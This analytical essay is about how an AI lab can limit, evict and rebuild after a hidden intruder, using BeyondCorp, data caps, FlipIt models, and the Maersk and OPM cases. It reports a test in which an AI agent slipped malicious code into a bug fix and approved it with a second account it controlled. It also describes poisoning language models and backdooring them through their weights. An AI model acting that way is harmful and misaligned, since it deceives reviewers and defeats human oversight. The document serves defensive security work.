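In 2009 Google, like most companies, relied on a guarded network perimeter. A computer in the office could reach internal services directly, while one outside had to connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which in effect put it inside the perimeter. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) notes that an attacker who gets past such a perimeter has relatively easy access to everything behind it.

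BeyondCorp is Google's version of zero trust, a design in which being inside the network grants no access and the company checks the user and device behind each request. A later guide by Google traces the project to Operation Aurora. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) instead says the old model's problems had become clear by 2011, and gives several reasons that had little to do with Aurora. Employees disliked the VPN, contractors needed access to only a few services, and people kept bringing infected laptops into the office. Google might therefore have built much of BeyondCorp even if nobody had broken in.

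Google first needed a list of its own devices. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that combined more than 15 data sources and received about three million updates a day. One source might identify a laptop by its asset number, another by its hard drive and a third by its network hardware, so Google's software had to match the records that described the same machine. Repairs that moved parts between machines made this harder. An error as small as a mistyped serial number could lock an employee out.

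Google then gave each computer a certificate that identifies it, along with a matching private key. The computer must prove it holds the key whenever it connects. If the key is in a secure chip, a thief can't copy it to another machine. A certificate doesn't grant access by itself, and if one turns up on the wrong computer, the inventory detects the mismatch and lowers the level of trust.

The inventory also places each device in a trust tier. To qualify for a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, the latest security patches and consistent records from every source. A laptop without a critical patch might have access only to the service that repairs it, and a laptop reported stolen has no access at all.

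Google enforced these decisions with an access proxy, a server that receives every request to an internal application and forwards only those the rules allow. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that Google built it by extending the servers that already handled traffic to its public websites. Keeping the rules in one place made emergencies easier to handle. When Google learned of a flaw in software that came with its Chrome browser, it took 30 minutes to apply a company-wide rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions.

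The last part of the work was moving people off the trusted network. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google built a second network with no special privileges and moved computers to it. Google had considered closing off the old network one application at a time, but decided that this would be hard to coordinate and might stop people working. Before each move, a program on the computer recorded which of its connections the new network would block. If there were none, Google could move the computer automatically. Otherwise, engineers first changed the application or found another way to connect it.

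This survey also found unauthorised traffic and services that Google thought it had shut down. But the program tested whether a computer would still work on the new network and did not search for intruders, so an implant that communicated through ordinary web traffic could have passed the test and moved with the computer.

### How long it took

Google took years to require a certificate for every connection to its office network, and several more before it could use the trust tiers to determine which network a computer joined. Progress sped up once most browser-based applications were behind the proxy, and the automatic process moved more than half of all devices within a year.

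In the first phase, Google applied the new rules only to untrusted devices and left access from the privileged network unchanged. An intruder who already had a foothold on that network would have kept that access until Google moved the compromised computer off the network or restricted the service.

The migration took longest for employees whose software would not work through the proxy. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, 2023) describes groups of these employees, some with thousands of people, who stayed on the old privileged network. They included people in finance and physical security. After the early success, management lost interest, and Google turned off the system that had been identifying these cases. When the pandemic closed the offices, where the privileged network was, many of these teams switched to the VPN. In June 2023, more than 13 years after Aurora,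 Google was still moving the last of them from the VPN to something better.

Such leftovers are useful to an intruder, as Microsoft's old test system was in 2023.

### One request, checked

Suppose an engineer in a café wants to open Google's internal tool for reviewing code. Under BeyondCorp, the request goes through these steps:

1. The tool's web address leads to the access proxy, as it would if she were in the office.
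2. Her laptop presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
3. The proxy asks Google's identity system who she is. If she has not logged in recently, she has to do so.
4. The proxy checks the rules. Her laptop must be in a high enough tier, and she must belong to a group that may use the tool.
5. If both checks succeed, the proxy removes her login credential from the request, so that the tool can't reuse it, and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. It also records the user, the device and the decision.

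The proxy checks her next request too, so she could lose access in the middle of the afternoon if her laptop's tier fell.

Suppose an intruder controls a forgotten server in a Google office. On the old network, the intruder could have used the server to connect directly to the code-review tool and look for a flaw in the tool. Under BeyondCorp, the proxy refuses the request because the server has neither an approved certificate nor a logged-in user. Connecting from inside the office no longer helps much, though the intruder can still attack the proxy or other machines nearby.

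A stolen password is also less useful to an attacker. Google Cloud's *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd* explains that Google expected attackers to obtain some employees' credentials no matter what it did. Because the proxy also checks the device, somebody with only the engineer's password can't open the tool from their own computer.

Zero trust would probably have made part of Operation Aurora harder. The first victim's computer in China would have had no special route to internal servers in California, and the proxy would have blocked requests for code that this employee had no permission to see. But the intruders also took over the developers' computers, and from there they could have requested the code with an approved device and a genuine login.

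### Where zero trust stops

A compromised device that the company still trusts is therefore the most obvious gap. King, Janosko and colleagues (2018) observe in *BeyondCorp* that advanced attackers try to reuse the trust placed in a device, its credentials or its user. An implant on the engineer's laptop can wait for her to log in and then send its own requests. A secure chip doesn't prevent this, because the implant can use the key through the chip without copying it.

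Google tries to make laptops harder to compromise and to detect compromises when they happen. It prefers to allow only approved software, and its response team can withdraw trust from a machine that behaves suspiciously. King and colleagues still advise companies to assume that attackers will get past these measures. A laptop's tier depends partly on reports from its own software, which an implant deep enough in the machine might falsify.

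The proxy also relies on the identity system. An intruder who can forge identities, as the SolarWinds intruders did, could pass the user check without stealing anyone's password. But BeyondCorp checks the device separately, so the intruder would still need an approved machine. An attacker who stole the key that issues device certificates could make new ones, but the proxy would reject them until the inventory listed the devices. The inventory is therefore a valuable target, because anyone who could alter it might get their own computer approved.

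Zero trust offers even less protection against an authorised insider. Linwei Ding took Google's AI files through his legitimate account. The proxy can limit and record which files such a person opens, but it can't detect their intent.

BeyondCorp also doesn't cover every connection. In *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, Gonçalves and O'Malley (2019) expect that Google will probably always need some privileged networks to maintain equipment and deal with outages, and they note that traffic between servers in its data centres does not necessarily depend on BeyondCorp. In 2013 The Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had been copying data from the links between those data centres. Google needed to encrypt the links to prevent this, because checking employees' laptops would not have protected them. It later applied zero trust to its production systems as a separate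 project.

This limit matters for AI labs because model weights are mostly on servers. Even if a lab copied BeyondCorp perfectly for its staff, an intruder could still move around the computers that train its models.

### What made the redesign possible

Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online* describes billions of dollars of new investment after Aurora and thousands of security experts, though these figures cover all of Google's security work. Senior managers also supported BeyondCorp from the beginning, so the project team could ask other departments for help.

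Google's control over its own software may have mattered as much. Most of its internal applications already ran in a web browser, on systems similar to those behind its public services, and Google had a good list of them. It could often move one behind the proxy just by changing where the application's web address pointed. Programs from other companies were much harder to move. Some needed a direct connection to a shared disk, for example, and Google had to build encrypted tunnels for those it could not replace.

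BeyondCorp also saved employees time because they no longer had to use a VPN. Peck and colleagues roughly estimated that this time was worth more than the whole project cost. They were describing their own project and did not publish the calculation, but if they were right, little of that cost should be attributed to the intrusion.

A young AI lab might finish a similar redesign much sooner than Google did, because it has fewer employees and less old software, and it can buy zero trust products that did not exist in 2010. But labs that rent their data centres control less of their equipment than Google does. Unlike most labs, Google DeepMind can use the security its parent company has already built.

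### What the recovery proves

Google's experience is good evidence against the strongest form of the argument, that later security is wasted once a capable intruder has been inside. An intruder who had a password or access to the office network in 2009 could do little with it today. Most of the evidence that Google became harder to attack comes from Google, but the design is public and closes attack routes that worked before.

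There is much less evidence that Google removed every foothold. It has published far more about BeyondCorp than about how it evicted the intruders, and no outside investigator has released an examination of its systems. No public evidence connects a later breach to a foothold from Aurora but, as with the AI labs, that is only weak evidence that none survived. Google does record so much activity that it would have a better chance than most companies of noticing an old intruder.

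Google may also have had an easier problem than a lab that has missed an intruder for two years. If Markoff's source was right, the raid on Gaia lasted two days at most, and Google found out within weeks at most. That left the intruders little time after the theft to set up other ways back in before Google began looking for them. They could have been elsewhere in the network for longer, since the campaign had started months earlier and the alarms were new. But as far as is known, Google caught its intruders quickly, so its case is little evidence of how to recover from a long, undetected intrusion.

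Google did not get the stolen material back. It went on using Gaia and could change the code, so the stolen copy presumably became less useful with each revision. But if the intruders read the surveillance orders, any Chinese agent named in them could have stopped using Gmail or left the country before Google moved any laptops to the new network.

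## Limiting an intruder who may still be inside

Google's redesign made a foothold on its office network much less useful, whether or not the Aurora intruders still had one. This suggests the main reply to the argument's second premise. Hardening may not remove an intruder, but a lab can still limit what the intruder could copy or change. Unlike eviction, these limits work even if nobody knows the intruder is there.

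*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, an essay on AI and security, offers some general evidence that such limits help. It reports an analysis of 70 breaches, which found that three controls could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them: login keys kept in hardware, machines that run only approved programs, and networks that block every outgoing connection not on an approved list. The estimate is one author's judgement in hindsight and doesn't separate the effect of each control.

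### Caps on outgoing data

Model weights are unusually large for valuable secrets, so a lab can limit theft by capping the data that leaves the computers where it keeps them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing AI models' answers, explains that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, an attacker can't steal more than that, whatever method they use. The lab doesn't need to know where the implant is or which flaw let the attacker in.

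The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. Dean estimates that a leading model takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

| Speed available to the thief | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
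| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years |

At the highest speed, the thief might finish before anyone looked at an alert. At one megabit per second, the theft would take six months, and by then the lab would probably have a better model.

The cap must leave room for the data customers need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab sends its users one terabyte of text a day, an average of 93 megabits per second. The cap can't be lower than that, and a thief who used all of it could copy the weights in two days. But customers would then receive nothing, and the lab would certainly notice. A thief who took a less obvious 10% would need 20 days, and one who took 1% would need 200.

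A lab could lower the cap by compressing what it sends to customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports that, in tests on real chatbot conversations, a language model compressed the text to 18% of its size, by the paper's measure, and versions adapted to each topic reached 9%. The paper also suggests a stricter arrangement for the most capable models. A weaker model would write each answer and send the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits would have to leave the protected computers. This arrangement helped on several sets of science and programming problems but did little for competition mathematics, and nobody has tested it on open-ended work such as writing or advice.

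Thieves can also compress a model's weights before sending them out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days, so a lab should set its cap on outbound data for a much smaller file than the one it stores.

A slower theft also gives the lab more time to notice. If the chance of detection each day is p and the theft takes T days, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p were 2%, a number chosen only for illustration, this probability would be 96% for a two-day theft, 67% for 20 days and 2% for 200 days.

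Brown and colleagues use this formula with a fixed daily chance of detection, but a thief who copies more slowly may also be harder to spot. If a 200-day theft had only a 0.2% chance of detection each day, the thief would again finish undetected 67% of the time. The cap would delay the theft without making it less likely to succeed. A lab therefore needs a way to notice intruders that doesn't depend on how much data they move, such as checking for unexpected logins.

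### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block traffic if an unusual volume suggests a theft. The company expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". It added that setting the limits had forced it to work out how data left its internal systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

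Anthropic made a more modest claim in its February 2026 risk report, writing that the limits make large thefts of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It did not publish the rate. The limits were still on its list of controls in August, though the public version omits some of the caveats. Outsiders therefore can't tell which row of the table above is closest to Anthropic's position.

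A lab could go further and run its models on networks with almost no outside connection. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, and it planned to start running models in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic used the prototypes mainly to test how much the restrictions would slow people down, and did not give them matching physical security. It aims to finish most of a broader programme of security improvements by July 2027.

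The October update also describes a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began digitally signing all model output that moves around its internal systems. The signatures have so far revealed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic's stated aim is to protect the integrity of the output, but this kind of check could also support a cap. An intruder may try to hide stolen data in ordinary-looking answers to customers, and would have less room to do so if the lab could confirm that the model had written those answers.

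### What gets past a cap

Algorithmic secrets are so small that a bandwidth cap low enough to stop their theft would also stop staff from sending email. The kilobyte that Dean thought might hold an important part of a month's discoveries would take less than a tenth of a second to send at 100 kilobits per second, the slowest speed in the table. Ten megabytes of research notes would take 80 seconds at one megabit per second.

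Copying a model by distillation takes more data, but still much less than stealing the weights. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the copying model. If each transcript were 50 kilobytes, an invented figure, sending 10,000 of them would take 67 minutes at one megabit per second. The data would also leave as answers to apparently normal customers, which the cap has to allow.

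A cap on outbound data does little against sabotage, because an intruder can poison training data by sending instructions in, without sending large files out. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. In October Anthropic added goals for physical security at data centres, saying these goals matter more as it builds its own.

The intruder must not be able to change the cap. If the same administrators manage the cap and the servers behind it, someone who steals one administrator's login can raise the cap and then copy the weights. It would be safer to enforce the cap on a separate device with its own small staff.

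### Fewer copies, encryption and a second signature

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it fails to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | Copying weights over the network | Algorithmic secrets; the integrity of models |
| Fewer copies of the weights | Finding a poorly guarded copy | The copies that remain; what staff know |
| Encryption while in use | Reading weights from a compromised machine's memory | Research notes and code elsewhere; weights that somebody has already altered |
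| Approval by two people | Theft or tampering through one account | Secrets that many people use every day |
| Frequent replacement of keys and machines | Keeping access for long | Anything the intruder has already copied |

Each copy of the weights gives an intruder another chance to steal them. If a lab kept copies at four sites, and each had an independent 5% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance that the weights would be stolen that year would be about 19%. Commercial labs can't easily limit themselves to one site. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic offered its best model through its own service and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic does block its systems from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, which should prevent employees from leaving copies in unguarded places. Having too few copies is also a risk, since a lab that suspects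 tampering needs an older copy for comparison.

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk, but a machine has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is a way of keeping them secret during use:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its administrator, can't read.
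2. The processor signs a report that identifies the software running in that area.
3. A separate key server compares the report with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the decryption key to the protected area.
4. The software decrypts the weights there and runs the model.

An implant outside the machine's protected area would see only encrypted data. But an intruder who can add a program to the approved list can get the decryption key without breaking any encryption, and a flaw in approved software might expose the weights. The hardware can also be attacked. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas with equipment that cost less than $1,000, although they needed physical access to the computer.

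A simpler precaution is to require a second person to approve access to the weights, so that an intruder with one employee's login, or a single disloyal employee, can't open them alone. Applying the same rule to changes in training code and data can protect a model's integrity. The rule is impractical for algorithmic secrets, because researchers use them all day and nobody could approve every document they open.

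The rule also depends on the second account belonging to someone else. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent, running without its normal safeguards, tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It hid the code in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. An intruder who has taken over a lab's identity system could do something similar.

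Replacing credentials and machines frequently shortens the time an intruder can use stolen or compromised ones. Anthropic makes employees with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. It also rejects sensitive requests from unapproved network locations, so a stolen session token should be useless on the thief's own computer. As with Google's access proxy, an implant on the employee's laptop could get around both measures, so the lab would also have to clean or replace the laptop.

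### The FlipIt game

A lab that replaces keys and machines has to decide how often to do it. The security company RSA suffered a serious intrusion in 2011, and researchers there developed a game to study this kind of problem. As van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, describe it, the game has four main rules:

- A defender and an attacker compete to control one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. The defender has it at the start.
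- Either player can move at any time. Whoever moves takes control, or keeps it if they already had it.
- Every move has a cost.
- Neither player can see the other's moves. In the basic game, a player has to move to find out who was in control.

For the attacker, a move is a successful break-in. For the defender, it is a reset, such as changing a password or reinstalling a server. Each player's score is

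share of time in control − (cost of a move × number of moves per day)

where the cost is measured in days of control. If a reset is as costly to the lab as losing control for half a day, and the lab resets every 30 days, the resets reduce its score by 0.5/30, or about 0.017.

Suppose that the defender resets every 30 days and the attacker breaks in every 90 days. Each player picks the date of the first move at random and then keeps to a fixed interval. The attacker's share of the time follows in three steps:

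1. Take any 30-day period between two resets. The attacker moves once every 90 days, so the chance of a break-in during this period is 30/90, or one third.
2. If there is a break-in, it is equally likely to come at any point in the period. On average it comes halfway through, so the attacker has control for 15 days before the next reset.
3. The attacker's average control is therefore ⅓ × 15 = 5 days out of every 30, or one sixth of the time.

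If the defender resets every D days and the attacker breaks in every A days, the attacker is in control for a fraction D/(2A) of the time when D is no greater than A, and 1 − A/(2D) when D is greater. Against an attacker who breaks in every 90 days, resetting every 15 days instead of every 30 would halve the attacker's share from one sixth to one twelfth. A lab that reset only every 180 days would lose control for three quarters of the time.

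Frequent resets can also make an attack pointless. If resets happen every 30 days, each break-in gives the attacker an average of 15 days of control, so an attacker who thinks that isn't worth the effort of breaking in does better by not attacking. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend making resets easy enough to do often. They saw great potential in virtual machines, which an organisation can rebuild from a stored image with much less work than a physical computer. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to these machines, and to password changes and key replacement.

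The one-sixth result depends on the attacker not knowing the schedule. If the lab always resets on the same day of the month, an attacker who learns the day can break in just afterwards. The attacker then gets almost 30 days from each break-in instead of 15, and controls the system for a third of the time. An attacker who could return after every reset would have control almost continuously. If the lab varied the gaps at random around the same 30-day average, using the exponential pattern that van Dijk and colleagues studied, an attacker who broke in every 30 days would have control about 63% of the time.

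Passwords also give attackers an advantage because someone who steals one can check whether it still works by trying to log in, while the owner can't tell from changing it whether anyone had stolen it.

The game also measures control by time, which suits an attacker who wants to read email for years but not one who needs to get in only once. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy the weights in far less than a single 15-day stay. Frequent resets therefore work best alongside a cap on transfer speed. At one megabit per second, copying the weights takes 185 days of access. A thief with access only a sixth of the time would need about three years, even if they could resume after each reset and the lab never changed the weights.

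### Several footholds, and insiders

Real networks contain many machines, and an intruder may need only one. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources. According to *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), it covers two cases, one in which the attacker must control all of the resources to win and one in which controlling any of them is enough.

Suppose a lab has five servers and an attacker holds each one a sixth of the time, independently of the others. If the attacker needs all five at once, they have access (1/6)⁵, or about 0.01%, of the time, but if any one will do, they have access 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%, of the time. Eviction is closer to the second case, because an intruder who keeps one foothold keeps access.

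With the same 30-day interval and 90-day break-ins, resetting all the servers on the same day reduces the attacker's access from 60% to 54% of the time, because the servers are more often all clean at once. It also prevents an intruder on one server from using it to reinfect the others as soon as the lab has cleaned them, a danger this calculation doesn't include.

Resetting a machine does not remove a disloyal employee. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) models an insider who takes part of a resource's value while the defender still controls it. If a lab controls its systems for five sixths of the time but an insider leaks 10% of their value during that time, the lab keeps only 75% of the value. Resetting more often would increase the lab's time in control but would not change the share the insider leaks.

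### When a reset doesn't work

So far, every reset has restored control to the defender. Suppose instead that each reset independently has an 80% chance of removing the intruder. The chance that an intruder survives n resets is then 0.2ⁿ, which is 4% after two and 0.8% after three. Repetition makes up for unreliable resets in this case, although the attacker's share in the game with 30-day resets and 90-day break-ins still rises from 17% to about 25%.

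Failures are independent if they come from chance mistakes, such as a technician missing a laptop one month and remembering it the next, but not if the implant is in a place that the reset doesn't touch. For example, an implant in firmware will survive every reinstallation of the operating system.

Now suppose that resets still succeed 80% of the time on average, but the lab's usual reset always removes the implants left by four out of five break-ins and never removes the rest. With about four break-ins a year, the chance that the attacker has a permanent foothold is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, after one year and 83% after two. Once that happens, the attacker has control all the time, despite the monthly resets. A lab that knew only its average success rate couldn't tell which situation it was in.

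Van Dijk and colleagues describe a version of the game that models part of this problem. The attacker can use either a publicly known flaw or an undisclosed one, which takes more resources. The defender can patch a machine or use more resources to reinstall its software. Patching restores control only if the attacker used the known flaw, while reinstalling always works in this version. If the attacker had an implant in firmware, reinstalling would not restore control either, and the defender would need a third move that takes still more resources.

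A lab should therefore vary its resets. It might reinstall servers every month, replace some hardware each year, and occasionally recreate its stored images from original sources. The images are particularly important because if an intruder has altered the one used to rebuild virtual machines, every scheduled rebuild reinstalls the implant.

### When limits are enough

Limits answer the second premise well when the main worry is theft of the weights. The file is large and loses value with time, so a lab that can make the theft slow enough may not need to know whether an intruder is present. Limits are also cheaper for a lab with no particular sign of an intrusion, since it would want a cap, fewer copies and regular replacement against new attackers anyway.

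They do little to protect algorithmic secrets. An intruder who can read the researchers' messages needs only seconds to send out each new discovery, and the lab can't withhold these secrets from its own researchers. Separating projects would reduce what one foothold exposes, but the lab has to remove the foothold to stop the leak. It also has to remove the foothold if it fears sabotage, because even brief access could be enough to alter a training run.

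A rebuild is also necessary if the intruder may control the systems that enforce the limits. An intruder who can forge identities can supply both approvals needed to open the weights, and one who controls the key server can release the decryption key to their own program. Another strong reason to rebuild is evidence that an implant has returned after a reset with no sign of a new break-in, since this suggests that the same reset will keep failing.

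In less clear cases, a lab could start by rebuilding the systems that enforce its limits: the identity system, the key server, the device that caps outgoing data and the stored images. These are a small part of its equipment. If it rebuilds them from sources that no intruder could have altered, it can rely on the limits while it decides whether to rebuild the rest of the network.

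## Rebuilding from clean sources and the cost of starting late

A lab that searches its network for an intruder's footholds can't be sure it has found them all. A clean rebuild makes the search unnecessary. The lab builds a second network from sources the intruder could not have altered, moves its work there and shuts the old network down. This is the surest way to remove an intruder, and the argument's fifth premise depends largely on what a rebuild costs.

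### Building the new network

A rebuild has six steps:

1. Buy hardware that has never been part of the old network.
2. Set up a new identity system on it.
3. Create new keys and passwords.
4. Install fresh copies of other companies' software, and rebuild the lab's own programs from source code that it has checked.
5. Bring over only the data that the lab needs, after examining it.
6. Close the old network.

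Each step relies on the ones before it, as in CISA's eviction steps. If the lab created new keys on an old machine, an implant could copy them.

Replacing hardware removes any implant in the old machines' firmware, but the new machines may contain one added at the factory. Harris and Harris worry about the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature and power. It runs even when the server is off, and it can read the firmware that starts the operating system. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of these chips, so a lab that replaces all its servers will probably get the same kind of controller again. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to inspect critical components with X-rays and electrical tests, and to test a sample of AI chips before accepting the rest. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence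 was to control everything from mining the minerals to assembling the machine, which no lab can do. In practice, whether a source is clean depends on the intruder. Sealed servers from an ordinary supplier are good enough if the intruder came in through the network and has no access to factories.

Repairing in place is riskiest for a lab's identity system. Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* explains why, using the company's Active Directory as an example. Several servers hold copies of the same database of accounts, and a change on one spreads to the others. If an intruder adds a secret administrator account, erasing and reinstalling every server won't remove it, because each fresh server copies the database with that account in it. Microsoft concludes that the owner can never fully trust the database again without a record of every change the attacker made or a backup known to be good.

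A clean backup is hard to identify. When Microsoft assessed compromised networks, it commonly found that the attackers had arrived weeks, months or even years before the event the victim thought was the first breach. A backup from the week before that event would probably include the attackers' accounts.

Microsoft therefore recommends building a small new identity system for the most important users and data, and assuming that the old one is compromised. The old network may trust accounts from the new one, but never the reverse. During the move, engineers with new accounts can therefore still open files on the old network, but nobody can use an old account to open anything on the new one.

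Microsoft also advises against copying accounts to the new network. A Windows account can carry identifiers from earlier networks, and it keeps the access each identifier once had. An intruder could add an administrator's identifier to an ordinary employee's account, and the employee would then unknowingly bring administrator rights into the new network. Creating a new account for each person avoids this. Likewise, the lab installs new computers and copies only the data to them. Google instead moved its existing computers to BeyondCorp, a less disruptive but riskier approach.

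Creating new keys is easy, but getting everyone to stop accepting the old ones takes longer, because cloud companies, suppliers and customers may have copies. A few keys can't be changed without building a new network. Brown, in an article for the security training organisation SANS, explains that Microsoft's advice for stolen administrator privileges differs from its advice for a stolen backup key. Windows uses this key to recover secrets, such as saved passwords, that employees' computers have encrypted. Microsoft provides no supported way to replace it, so an organisation whose key is stolen has to move its users to a new domain, meaning a new set of accounts and servers.

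The lab can then download other companies' programs again, and compile its own with tools from an independent source, as Wheeler's test for corrupted compilers suggests. Microsoft would leave out any program its maker no longer supports, and either replace it or keep it on the old network. The lab's own source code is harder to replace with a clean copy, because it exists only on the old network. According to Nevo, a leading lab's codebase can run to billions of lines, so nobody can read it all. The lab could start by reviewing the programs that will handle the weights, and the changes made since the earliest date an intruder might have arrived.

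### What the lab carries across

A clean network is useless to a lab until the lab copies its code, data and models onto it, and any of these may contain changes the intruder made.

| What the lab moves | How tampering could come with it | What the lab can do |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A backdoor that looks like an ordinary change | Review recent changes; compare with copies that employees or partners kept elsewhere |
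| Backups | The intruder arrived before the lab made them | Restore documents and data, but not programs or accounts |
| Training data | Altered or added documents | Download public data again; check the rest against old fingerprints |
| Model weights | Someone edited the file, or poisoned the data behind it | Check the file against an old fingerprint; train the model again |

A fingerprint here is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint, so a lab that recorded the fingerprint of a model's weights when training finished can later tell whether anybody has edited them. This works only if the lab kept the number somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. It can't detect tampering before or during training, because the recorded fingerprint would be that of an already altered model.

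Thiergart and colleagues describe a procedure for bringing in data from outside. The data waits in a staging area, physically separate from the lab's internal systems, while automated tools check it for poisoning and other attacks. People then review whatever the tools flag. The lab records which version of each tool checked which data, so that it can check the data again when the tools improve. The procedure is meant for outside sources, but a lab leaving a compromised network would have good reason to treat its own old files the same way. Its weak point is detection, since Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available tools are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

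A small amount of poisoned data may be enough to compromise a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). The researchers added documents that taught each model to produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the added documents made up less than two parts in a million of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

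Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and today's leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show that 250 documents could teach such a model to sabotage something subtly. But an intruder who could write to a lab's training data could easily add 250 documents, or 25,000, and the lab would have to find them among billions of others. Downloading the public part of the data again would remove the intruder's additions, but not any poison on the public web itself.

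Checking the finished model is also unreliable. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, found that a very small edit to the weights can plant a hidden behaviour. In its tests, automated checks that had no clean copy for comparison flagged 91.4% of the altered models and 9.7% of the unaltered ones. If a lab had 200 saved versions of its models and an intruder had altered one, checks of this quality would probably catch it, along with about 19 innocent ones. The lab would then have about 20 models to examine closely instead of 200. Tanveer (2026) writes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that his own scanning method helps investigators decide what to examine but can't certify that a model is clean.

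Further training on clean data may not remove what an intruder planted. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarises earlier research in which harmful effects survived later training even though only 0.01% to 0.1% of the original data was poisoned. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns against assuming that clean training removes a backdoor. It adds that an attacker can leave the weights alone and tamper with an AI agent's stored memories, instructions or plug-ins. A lab that checks only the weights could carry the tampered components into its rebuilt system.

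AI models also write software, which creates a problem similar to the one with Thompson's compiler. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code by February 2025, and the share has grown since. If a lab used a tampered model to help rebuild its programs, the model could put a backdoor into clean source code. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, this one would be visible to anyone who read the code, but the reviewer might be another copy of the same model. No such case is publicly known. A lab could guard against it by having people, or a model from another company, review the code that controls access to the weights.

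The most thorough solution is to retrain the model on data the lab trusts. This is expensive for a model already in use, but labs replace their models often. A lab could keep its current models on the old network until it retires them and train only the next one on the new network, much as Microsoft suggests letting an old identity system empty gradually. This saves less if the lab, like many others, trains new models on text that the old ones generated, because that text would have to pass the same checks.

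### How long a rebuild takes

The shipping company Maersk is the best-known example of a very fast rebuild. On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through a tampered software update and made Maersk's computers unusable across its ports, offices and ships. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports that staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to the company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe. He thought this would normally take at least six months, according to CIO Dive. Meanwhile, Maersk worked almost without computers, and its business volume fell by 20%.

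The full rebuild probably took longer than ten days. Deloitte, which sent more than 130 people to help, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks. Snabe may have been counting only the time until the main systems worked again. Estimates of Maersk's losses range from $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk also had an easier problem than a lab with a hidden spy. NotPetya destroyed data, so the company knew at once that it had been hit and could see which machines were affected. It wanted its old systems back and had little reason to suspect its older files. Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown* describes how the company recovered its identity system from a single undamaged server in Ghana. A lab that suspected a spy couldn't safely do the same, because its surviving server would have copied the intruder's secret accounts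 along with every other change to the database, and would still have looked healthy. Maersk's experience is therefore good evidence of how quickly a determined company can install machines, but we can learn little from it about how long it takes to decide what to put on them.

OPM, the US government's personnel agency, attempted a task closer to a lab's, because its intruders were spies. After discovering the first of them in 2014, it planned to secure its existing network, then decided to move everything to a new one called the Shell. *Flash Audit Alert* (McFarland, 2015) describes four phases: secure the old network, build the new one, move every system across, and dismantle the old equipment. McFarland, the agency's inspector general, agreed with the aim but expected the project to fail.

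OPM estimated that the first two phases would cost $93 million, but it had no proper cost estimate for the move itself. It expected the move to take 18 to 24 months, even though it was still working out what systems it had. McFarland thought that schedule was far too optimistic. A few years earlier, a fairly well-run project to move a single financial system had taken two years and cost more than $30 million.

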